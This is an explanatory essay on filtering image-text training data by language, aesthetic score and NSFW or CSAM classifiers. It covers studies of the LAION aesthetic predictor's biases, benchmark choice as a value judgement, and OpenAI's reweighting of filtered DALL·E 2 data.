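Researchers routinely compare models on ImageNet and COCO, two long-established collections of labelled pictures that come mostly from a few Western countries. The English-only model did better on both, but it sometimes mistook landmarks outside the West for Western ones, for example labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. It also recognised 62.4% of the household items in the richest homes but only 29.9% in the poorest. The translated data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points.

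Pouget and colleagues also looked for ways to avoid the trade-off. When they trained on translated data from all languages and used only English pairs for the last sixth of training, the model matched the English-only model on ImageNet (70.3%) and still did better on landmarks (45.9%), but it kept little more than a third of the gain on landmarks. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training, with five parts English to one part translated, worked slightly better, at 70.3% and 46.4%. Training only on English pairs therefore sacrificed some knowledge of landmarks without improving ImageNet accuracy, though any further gain on landmarks did lower ImageNet accuracy.

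Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) got a more favourable result in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* by translating the texts of 128 million DataComp pairs into English before filtering them by how well text and image matched. English pairs had dominated the selection without translation, although they were only about a third of the pool, but most of the pairs selected after translation were originally in other languages. The model trained on the new selection scored 32.9% on ImageNet, compared with 31.6% for the usual selection and 28.3% for one restricted to English. Combining the usual selection with the new one gave 33.6%. Accuracy on GeoDE rose for every region, and most for Africa.

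These gains came from letting in different image-text pairs, about a third of them with pictures that the usual filter had rejected. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the original selection and only translated its texts, the ImageNet score fell to 30.4%.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether data from other languages helps or hurts on ImageNet, most likely because they differ in scale. In a pool of 128 million pairs, good English captions are scarce enough that adding good captions from other languages clearly helps. Pouget and colleagues had far more English data, so pairs in other languages mostly replaced English pairs that suited ImageNet. When they filtered out about 60% of the data using a scorer trained on many languages, the loss on ImageNet fell to 0.6 points, but the gain on GeoDE almost vanished. Developers who train on billions of pairs should therefore expect some trade-off.

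For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected an even larger set of 100 billion pairs and found that CLIP filtering still reduced cultural diversity. Their filtered set also contained only English text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of CLIP from that of language. In another experiment, they raised seven languages that were rare in the data, including Swahili and Telugu, to 1% of the training examples each. Results improved for those languages and on culturally varied tests, with little loss for common languages. The study is not fully independent of *No Filter*, since both come from Google DeepMind and share several researchers.

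Some scorers also work in many languages now. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) reports that a multilingual CLIP model can match or beat specialised methods at judging captions. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a multilingual model that scores 78.2% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for its predecessor, and is far better at matching pictures with captions in 36 languages. The developers changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that a model can improve on both ImageNet and multilingual matching.

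Some lean towards English was probably hard to avoid in 2021, when CLIP was new. But even then, a developer could have reduced it by ranking pairs within each language and keeping the top 30% of each, which would have kept English at 35.5% of the data. This would have let in some worse captions in other languages and excluded some better English ones. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) similarly suggests filtering different subgroups to different degrees.

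Recaptioning further weakens the case for the old filter, because bad alt-text is no reason to discard a picture if the developer is going to replace the text anyway. But developers who build on LAION's data can't recover what its CLIP filter removed, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists keeping captions in a target language among the typical steps in preparing data for CLIP-style models. Translating captions also has a drawback, because people who write in different languages tend to mention different things about the same picture. For this reason, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) recommends captions by native speakers over translations where possible.

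### How the benchmark defines quality

When researchers say that a filter selects high-quality data, they usually mean that a model trained on the selection scores well on a set of tests, so what counts as quality depends on the tests. About 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Britain, according to work that Nguyen and colleagues cite. If a filter drops pictures of Turkish waterside houses and keeps more American garages, the model's ImageNet score may well go up, and the developer will conclude that the data got better.

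*Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes earlier methods that select training pairs by their similarity to test examples. Changing the scorer also changes which test results improve. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) presents a filter that helps much more with matching pictures to captions than with classifying pictures. The researchers suspect that their scorer favours fluent, readable text, which matters more for matching.

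Whether more training data appears to improve a model can depend on the test. Wang and colleagues trained models on 10 billion and on 100 billion unfiltered image-text pairs, using the same amount of computing. The larger set brought no significant improvement on the standard Western-centred tests, but it raised accuracy at identifying the country of a Dollar Street photograph from 35.9% to 41.7%.

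DataComp's organisers didn't rely on ImageNet alone. Their 38 tasks include GeoDE and Dollar Street, but in a plain average each counts for one thirty-eighth, or less than 3%. Averaging looks neutral, yet it still sets a rate of exchange between tasks. Suppose a developer cares only about ImageNet and landmarks, and has to choose between the English-only and translated data in the table. Let w be the weight on landmarks, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on ImageNet. The translated data is better when

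w × 5.62 > (1 − w) × 2.13, that is, when w > 0.27.

A developer who gives landmarks a weight of 0.2 should choose the English-only data, and one who gives them 0.4 should choose the translated data.

The choice of benchmark is therefore a value judgment, and often open to dispute. A company that sells an English-language product to American advertisers has reason to care most about the pictures its customers will request, while a public library in Nairobi that relies on the same model has reason to want it to recognise local buildings. Each can see that the other's aim is worthwhile. Hong and colleagues object that the builders of these filters never explained why they chose their tests.

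The disagreement isn't always about values. Nguyen and colleagues improved results on both ImageNet and GeoDE, so a developer who kept the English-heavy selection would have had a worse dataset by either standard.

Like DataComp's tasks, these experiments didn't test image generation. An image generator will probably draw Turkish waterside houses badly if a filter has removed most pictures of them, but the size of that effect is unknown. Measuring it would require training two image generators that differ only in how their training data was filtered, then giving both the same prompts.

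## Quality as beauty

A dim, crooked photograph of a bicycle captioned "dim, crooked photograph of a bicycle" should pass a CLIP filter, but few developers want a model that draws bicycles that way unless asked. So they also filter images by aesthetic score. One widely used source of these scores is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, made in 2022 by Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION.

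### How the predictor scores a picture

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes training the predictor on pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10 according to how much they liked them. Its input is a picture's CLIP vector rather than the pixels. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b

The v's are the entries of the vector. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to the human ratings. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and −3 and the constant is 4. The red bicycle from the earlier example, with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 + 4 = 6. A picture with the vector (0, 0.8, 0.6) scores 0 + 0.8 − 1.8 + 4 = 3. At a cut-off of 4.5, only the bicycle passes.

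With a plain sum, if CLIP records a soft background the same way for portraits and street scenes, softness changes both scores by the same amount, even if the raters liked it only in portraits. Schuhmann tried more flexible formulas, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. LAION kept the sum because the team thought its ranking of LAION-5B's pictures looked best.

Schuhmann then scored all the LAION-5B pairs with English text and published subsets with different cut-offs.

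| Lowest score | Pairs kept | Approximate share of the English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 50% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the remaining pairs. The team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the subset with scores of at least 5, and other researchers have often fine-tuned image generators on the subset with scores of at least 6.5.

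### Which pictures score well

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures scoring at least 6.5 with those of all 1.2 billion pictures scoring at least 4.5. For each word, they calculated whether it appeared in the top group more or less often than chance would predict. Among identity terms, words for women ranked highest on this measure and appeared in 15,706 of the top captions. Pictures whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people were more likely to score below 6.5. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the top captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. Pictures whose captions mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to reach the top group than those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims.

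Captions that mentioned Asian or African people did better than those that mentioned Europeans. That doesn't fit a simple preference for white people, though Taylor and colleagues point out that captions rarely mention that someone is white.

As with CLIP filtering, differences between websites may explain part of these gaps. Twenty-five websites supplied 52% of the top group, and about half of them are not among the biggest suppliers of the 1.2 billion pictures. On many of these, such as DeviantArt and 500px, independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. If artists there depict women more often than online shops do, a filter that favoured art sites would also favour pictures of women. The comparison also starts at 4.5, so it can't show whom the lowest cut-off removed.

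Krea, a company that makes image generators, found a similar bias in the predictor. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's finding that the scores favour women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. CLIP filtering is biased in the same direction, so applying both filters probably strengthens the effect.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, most of them by Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 reached that score. One of Picasso's 762 works did, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107. Abstract paintings had a median score of 4.94, compared with 5.87 for landscapes.

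### Whose ratings the predictor learned from

The training ratings covered about 430,000 pictures from three sets. About 60% were photographs entered in contests on an English-language website, dpchallenge.com, between 2002 and 2012. These have an average of about 210 ratings each, which researchers copied from the site without the members' consent. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that 294 volunteers rated in 2022, and the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of these ratings. According to the set's documentation, the volunteers were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, who leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. The last 6% were pictures of logos, rated by 18 LAION volunteers. For most pictures in the two smaller sets, the "quality" rating is a single person's opinion.

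Contest voters judged each photograph against other entries on the same theme, and the researchers who collected the votes found that themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A predictor trained on the raw scores can therefore learn to give frightening pictures low scores, even though the voters compared them only with other frightening pictures.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and the other half give it 2, its average is 5.5. A cut-off of 6 drops that photograph, even though half the voters loved it, and keeps one that everyone gave a 6. According to the same researchers, the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. They published all the votes for each photograph so that others could see the spread, but Schuhmann trained on the averages.

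In a video that Taylor and colleagues found through an old chat message, Schuhmann said that using each set once, instead of repeating one to give it more weight, was also a matter of taste. Schuhmann presented the predictor as unfinished and asked for volunteers to improve it. By January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

This history helps explain some of the results, since a program that learned mostly from contest photographs might well give high scores to realistic views of cities and mountains. But it can't show that other raters would have led to different scores, because CLIP's vectors also affect the scores. Someone could test this by fitting the same formula to ratings from another group, such as Nigerian painters, and comparing the two rankings.

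### Whether the taste is Western

Taylor and colleagues say the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that its scores reflect white, Western tastes. Their main evidence comes from 249,351 pictures of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, of which only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The 177 included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The table shows nine of the museum's 19 departments.

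| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
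| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The zeros for African, Oceanian, Egyptian and Islamic art are weaker evidence for the "Western taste" reading than they seem, because Greek and Roman art also has a zero, and its median is the lowest in the museum. European academies treated Greek and Roman art as the model of beauty for centuries.

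Whether a work is flat seems to matter more than where it comes from. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Only one of the 37,709 pictures in the European department reached 6.5. At that rate, we would expect 0.16 such pictures among the 6,191 from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, so finding none tells us very little. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern.

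The Japanese prints also fit poorly with the "Western taste" reading. Taylor and colleagues attribute their high scores to the West's long fascination with "eastern" art. That may be right, but if high and low scores for non-Western art both count as evidence of Western taste, the museum's pictures can't test the idea. A better test would compare works in the same medium, such as Persian and European book paintings. The Islamic department holds many flat, figurative paintings, so if these scored well below similar European ones, flatness could not explain the difference.

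The WikiArt results also suggest that "Western" is too broad, since the low-scoring cubists and abstract painters were mostly Western. Taylor and colleagues propose "photorealism" as a more accurate name for what the predictor measures. That is closer, but Impressionist paintings, which have loose brushwork, had a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realist paintings. The predictor may give high scores to attractive views of recognisable places and people.

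Whatever the cause, filtering removes more of some cultures' art than of others' from the training data. When a culture's surviving art is mostly carvings, pots and textiles, a cut-off of 6.5 removes nearly all of it, even if the predictor scores European pots just as low.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested the LAION predictor and three other scorers on 210 photographs of real faces and on lighter and darker versions of each, made by changing only the brightness of the skin. Lightening and darkening both lowered the LAION predictor's scores on average, though it still leaned slightly towards lighter skin.

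The edit itself might have spoiled the pictures, so Xu also changed the brightness of everything except the skin. This lowered the scores about as much as the skin edit had, and blurring the whole picture lowered them about six times as much. Xu concludes that the effect mainly reflects a preference for fidelity to the original photograph rather than for a skin tone. This holds for the LAION predictor and in part for PickScore, another scorer, but not for the remaining two.

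Xu's results also suggest that audits using computer-generated faces can mislead. The LAION predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin on 54 such faces, but the effect disappeared on real photographs. Xu attributes the apparent preference mainly to other differences in how the image generator renders light and dark skin.

Xu's finding is compatible with the caption audit because the two studies measure different things. Xu subtracts each photograph's original score, which removes any difference between the originals. Suppose unedited photographs of one group average 5.5 and those of another average 5.0, and editing lowers each group's average by 0.1. Xu's method would show the same curve for both groups, yet a cut-off of 5.25 would remove far more pictures of the second group. Taylor and colleagues' method could detect that gap, but it couldn't show whether the faces, the lighting or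 the websites had caused it.

Xu notes that skin brightness is only one of the features by which people perceive race, and that the study doesn't examine captions or art. Xu found no reliable difference between ethnic groups in how much the LAION predictor penalised editing, but with about 30 faces per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Xu also cites a 2026 audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared matched pictures of people of different races and found that two of the other scorers, HPS and ImageReward, ranked white people highest.

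### Replacing the judges

Baidu's team replaced the LAION predictor with its own scorer, ERNIE-Image-Aes. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* says the old predictor scored AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots too high. The report attributes this to training data from AI-art communities, although these communities supplied only about a third of the predictor's training pictures.

The team showed annotators two pictures and asked which looked more pleasing, instead of asking for marks out of ten. People's marks drift over a long session, but choosing between two pictures doesn't require them to remember a scale. The team organised the choices as a Swiss-system tournament, where each round pairs pictures with similar results so far. This produces a reliable ranking with fewer comparisons. The pictures also covered more kinds of content, including posters, product shots and everyday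 snapshots.

These changes probably removed some errors that have nothing to do with taste. But the team still selected annotators for their taste. Candidates had to pass an "aesthetic calibration test", because the team found that people's aesthetic sensitivity varied and that training didn't reliably improve it. Such a test needs right answers, so someone's taste has to count as correct before the first tournament begins. When several annotators worked on one tournament, their standards conflicted, so the team gave each annotator a separate tournament.

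Baidu tested the new scorer on 1,000 pictures ranked by people with backgrounds in art, design and photography, many from Chinese art schools. The rank correlation with their judgements was 0.74 for the new scorer and 0.29 for LAION's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But these judges had passed the same calibration test, and the team had built the new scorer from the same kind of tournament. The new scorer predicts this group's taste much better than the old one does, which is useful to a company that wants that taste but is not evidence that the taste is better.

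The report's examples of bad scoring show that it treats beauty as quality. It criticizes a rival scorer, ArtiMuse, for giving high scores to amateur photographs of group dancing in public parks. Such photographs record ordinary life, even if most people may agree that they aren't beautiful. Because Baidu uses higher-scoring pictures more often in training, its model is trained on fewer of them.

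General-purpose AI models, which some developers now use to judge beauty, can also favour one group's taste. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of 19 models, including GPT-4o, with ratings from 438 people. On sharpness, colour and overall appeal, the models often agreed most closely with university-educated women aged 22 to 25. These models are now old, but the result shows that developers who use a model as a judge can adopt one group's taste without choosing to.

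### One standard or many

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, object to using a single aesthetic standard. They argue that the average taste a scorer learns belongs to no real person, and that a model tuned to it can override what an actual user asks for. They also argue that art needs ugliness, which the Dadaists, for example, used to confront the horror of the First World War. Guo and colleagues use the term "reversed alignment" for the possibility that people who keep getting polished pictures will adapt their wishes to the model.

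To test this, they rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for harsh lighting, clashing colours, gloomy moods and similar effects. They generated a picture from each original and each rewritten caption, then checked whether various scorers could identify which of the two better matched the rewritten caption. HPSv3, a scorer trained on human preferences, chose correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, was right 91% of the time, so the captions weren't too hard to understand.

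This may be because HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs of pictures on which annotators agreed almost completely, which excluded cases where tastes differ. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically score 10 to 15.

Tuning a generator with such scorers can make it follow prompts less closely. DanceFlux, a version of the FLUX model tuned partly on an earlier HPS scorer, drew happy faces well but often failed to draw sad, angry or frightened ones. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from a rewritten caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption did.

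This evidence mainly concerns tuning after the initial training, so it bears only indirectly on aesthetic cut-offs for training data. Models without this tuning did reasonably well on requests for unattractive images, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller relative of the model whose training data Stability AI describes as filtered. Moderate filtering may therefore leave a model able to draw ugly pictures on request, but Stability AI hasn't disclosed how strict its filters were.

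Developers can reply that most people who ask for a picture of a kitchen want an attractive one, so an attractive default saves them effort. Guo and colleagues largely accept this, agreeing that a model may follow majority taste when the user gives no instructions, as long as it obeys when the user asks for something else. The reply therefore defends a default well, but a strict cut-off less well. A user can override a default by typing "dingy", but that won't help much if the developer has removed nearly all the dingy kitchens from the training data.

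Keeping plain pictures in the training data leaves less training time for attractive ones, though this may do little harm to a capable model. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Nano Banana the rewritten captions, the HPSv3 scores of its pictures fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.1 for DanceFlux. They report that Nano Banana also makes excellent conventional pictures. One model can therefore do both, but it is unclear which training data made this possible, because Google hasn't published its aesthetic cut-offs.

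Some companies now advertise models with a particular taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents an "opinionated" model meant to avoid the oversaturated look of much AI art, and promotes its photorealism. Krea (2026) complains that most image models default to something "polished, safe, and nice". *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a newer model intended for a wide range of styles. An opinionated model still has one main taste, but users who know that taste can choose another model.

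Taylor and colleagues would replace the single score with descriptions. A program could measure how photorealistic a picture is, or how much motion blur it has, without treating either as good or bad. Developers could then state which qualities they had favoured, and artists could choose a model accordingly. This would make developers' choices easier to see and criticise, but developers would still have to decide how many blurred pictures to include in the training data. Personal taste scores don't remove that decision either, because they rank pictures from a model that has already been trained.

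## Removing sexual and violent images

NSFW filters remove images because training on them might make a model harmful, whereas aesthetic filters remove images that people wouldn't enjoy. Few people object to removing images of child sexual abuse, but the same filters can also remove painted nudes, medical photographs, breastfeeding mothers, scenes of queer life and photographs of war, and people disagree about whether those should be excluded.

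### Images of child sexual abuse

LAION tried to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of LAION-5B, but *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some got through. Thiel worked without viewing the pictures, first submitting links that LAION's own NSFW classifier had scored as most likely unsafe to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection centre checked the matches. Thiel then submitted other pictures whose vectors were close to those of the confirmed ones.

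404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected images and that outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the study found, in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so developers who downloaded the images earlier may have trained on more of them.

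LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the findings. It complained that a journalist had told it about them only a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and reported that it had compared its records with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION treats this figure as an upper limit on known abuse images because many of the links were probably dead.

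Matching fingerprints requires little judgement from the developer, because trained analysts have already examined each picture on the list. But a list can't contain pictures that nobody has reported. To catch some of those, LAION also removed pairs that had both suspicious words in the text and an NSFW score above 0.95. These came to about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the dataset. Even if there were five times as many abuse images as Thiel suspected, LAION removed about 4,000 pairs for each one. A second version of Re-LAION-5B, with a cut-off of 0.45 for sexual images in general, leaves out 176 million pairs.

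*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they look for abuse images in their training data. Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected cases in 2025, using an "over-inclusive threshold" that it says produces many false positives.

A threshold that makes sense for deleting pictures can be a poor one for reporting them. Amazon loses only one training picture when it deletes a false positive, but it also reported its matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It didn't include details of where the pictures came from, and the center said it could do nothing with the reports. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn criticises Amazon for sending so many reports and infers that many did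 not involve abuse images.

### The case for a broad filter

Removing known abuse images from the training data doesn't prevent a model from making new ones. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual activity looks like may be able to combine the two. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the abuse images in LAION-5B probably influence what models produce, but not necessarily much beyond what this ability already allows. A case study by the child-safety organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), likewise says Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unusually dangerous partly because it was trained on explicit pictures of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children.

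A developer who wants to prevent a model from combining children with sexual activity therefore has to consider removing lawful pictures of one or the other. Removing pictures of children seems to work badly. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that current methods give limited protection for closed models and none for open ones, and make it harder to depict children in innocent scenes. Removing pictures of adult sexual activity is the more obvious option.

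A broad filter also protects adults whose pictures were published without their consent. Thiel found many intimate pictures in LAION-5B that their subjects probably didn't want online. A classifier can't determine from a nude photograph whether the person consented to its distribution, and sometimes even experts can't tell whether the person is an adult. A developer who removes all such pictures doesn't have to settle either question.

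OpenAI gave another reason for filtering the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. It argued that a developer who filters out too much can train the model on more pictures later, but that it is much harder to remove something a model has already learned. The argument is strongest for models that people can download. A company that runs its model as a service can check every picture before the customer sees it, but it can't check pictures made on other people's computers.

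The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The scale of these harms helps explain why many people would accept heavy losses in models' other abilities, though the figures don't show how much the training data contributed. People can still look at Titian's paintings if a model can't generate nudes in his style, but a girl can't undo the harm once her classmates have passed round a fake nude of her.

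### How much filtering changes the output

This case depends on whether filtering works. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same image generator on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. A classifier called LlavaGuard had labelled 96,000 of the 7.94 million training pictures as unsafe. One dataset excluded these pictures, and others repeated them. LlavaGuard then classified the pictures each trained model generated from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

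| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, prompts seeking unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
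| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

The share of unsafe pictures in a dataset mattered more than their number. Two of the datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the model trained on the smaller one, where they made up 9.6% of the total, produced more unsafe outputs. Unsafe outputs also rose fastest when the share was low. Raising the share from zero to 1.2% increased them by 4 points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% increased them by less than one.

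On harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of every model's pictures as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues regard as false positives. This weakens but doesn't refute one of OpenAI's reasons for filtering, that an unfiltered model might return explicit pictures to people who hadn't asked for them. Other generators have done this. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts such as one about a picnic.

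Removing every picture that LlavaGuard had flagged cut unsafe outputs by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining unsafe outputs come from the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Other developers had already trained this encoder on web data. When Friedrich and colleagues switched to SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe associations, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 16.6% to 9.6% with the same filtered pictures. A model may also combine harmless parts, such as a person and a kitchen knife, into an unsafe scene.

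The filter worked much better on nudity than on violence. Nude pictures fell from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7% after the filter removed unsafe pictures from the training data. Violent pictures fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and pictures of disasters or emergencies didn't become less common.

The measures of quality barely changed. FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real photographs, stayed between 27.7 and 28.1 for the four largest datasets, whatever their share of unsafe pictures. But Friedrich and colleagues measured this with captions of everyday scenes, which would hardly reveal whether a model had become worse at drawing a Renaissance Venus or a mastectomy scar. The result shows that filtering needn't make ordinary pictures worse, but it doesn't establish how filtering affects contested ones.

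Most of the training pictures came from other image generators, FLUX and Midjourney, so the results may not hold for models trained on photographs from the web. "Unsafe" also means only that a classifier flagged the picture. Estimates of the unsafe share for the fully filtered model ranged from about 9% to 19% across four classifiers. This model was the safest of the large ones on all four, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

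Later training can also weaken the filter's effect. Friedrich and colleagues finished by training all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which their classifier had flagged. Unsafe outputs rose in every model, from 16.6% to 25.3% in the fully filtered one, perhaps because the models had become better at drawing in general. The models trained on cleaner data still produced fewer unsafe outputs than the others, but a developer can't assume that the full benefit of filtering will last.

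### What OpenAI's filter removed

OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 is old, but few developers have described the side effects of a filter so openly. The team defined what counted as sexual or violent, collected a few hundred examples of each category and of harmless pictures, and trained classifiers on them. It then improved the classifiers in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the classifiers had flagged, most of which were harmless, and the labels were used for further training. To find pictures that the classifiers had missed, the team searched for ones similar to those it already knew they had missed.

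OpenAI chose a final threshold that favoured recall over precision. Recall is the share of bad pictures that a filter catches, and precision is the share of caught pictures that are bad. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures. OpenAI says that most of the removed pictures didn't violate its content policy, so precision was below 50%. By the earlier formula for thresholds, this choice makes sense for someone who considers missing a bad picture much worse than removing an acceptable one.

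To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But it also drew men almost exclusively when prompted with "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew more men than women by a smaller margin.

The team then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that women may appear in sexual contexts online more often than men, so that even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of them. It also suggested that the classifiers may have wrongly flagged pictures of women more often.

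These counts don't fully explain the pictures of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common at the start, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. The loss may have been larger among pictures of people at work, or the generator may have exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI didn't publish how many men and women each model drew, so outsiders can't tell.

### Repairing the proportions

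OpenAI kept the filters and corrected the imbalance by reweighting the remaining images. It explained the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Counting each remaining dog twice in training gives the two animals equal weight again.

Real datasets don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of both. Each picture's weight was

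weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

where the P's are the classifier's probabilities. In OpenAI's example, a picture with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

In the animal example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered sample and 1/3 of the filtered one, so the probability that a dog came from the unfiltered data is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, the probability is (1/2) / (1/2 + 2/3) = 3/7, and the weight is 0.75. The formula therefore correctly counts each dog twice as much as each cat.

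OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, built on a small CLIP model. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give the same weight to every picture that could have survived the filter, so the weighting would correct nothing. A weaker one detects only that broad kinds of pictures, such as pictures of dogs, have become rarer.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. But reweighting can't restore the variety lost to filtering, because it only makes the model train on the remaining pictures more often. If a filter removes every photograph of breastfeeding, reweighting can't bring that subject back.

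OpenAI weighted the filtered data to match the distribution of the unfiltered dataset. It wanted to keep the filter from making the model more biased than the web data already was, and said that correcting the original data was a separate and difficult problem. Even if the weighting had worked perfectly, the model would still have shown mostly men as CEOs, as the unfiltered model did. Showing equal numbers of men and women would have required different weights.

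For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, partly to have more training data and partly to reduce the bias against generating women. It also checked generated images with a separate classifier. This shows that the losses from earlier filtering weren't inevitable, at least for a company that runs its own service.

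### Which harmless pictures the classifiers flag

Later audits support OpenAI's suspicion about its classifiers. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three common NSFW classifiers in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more mistakes with lighter-skinned people and with younger people, so the errors don't only affect groups that are usually disadvantaged.

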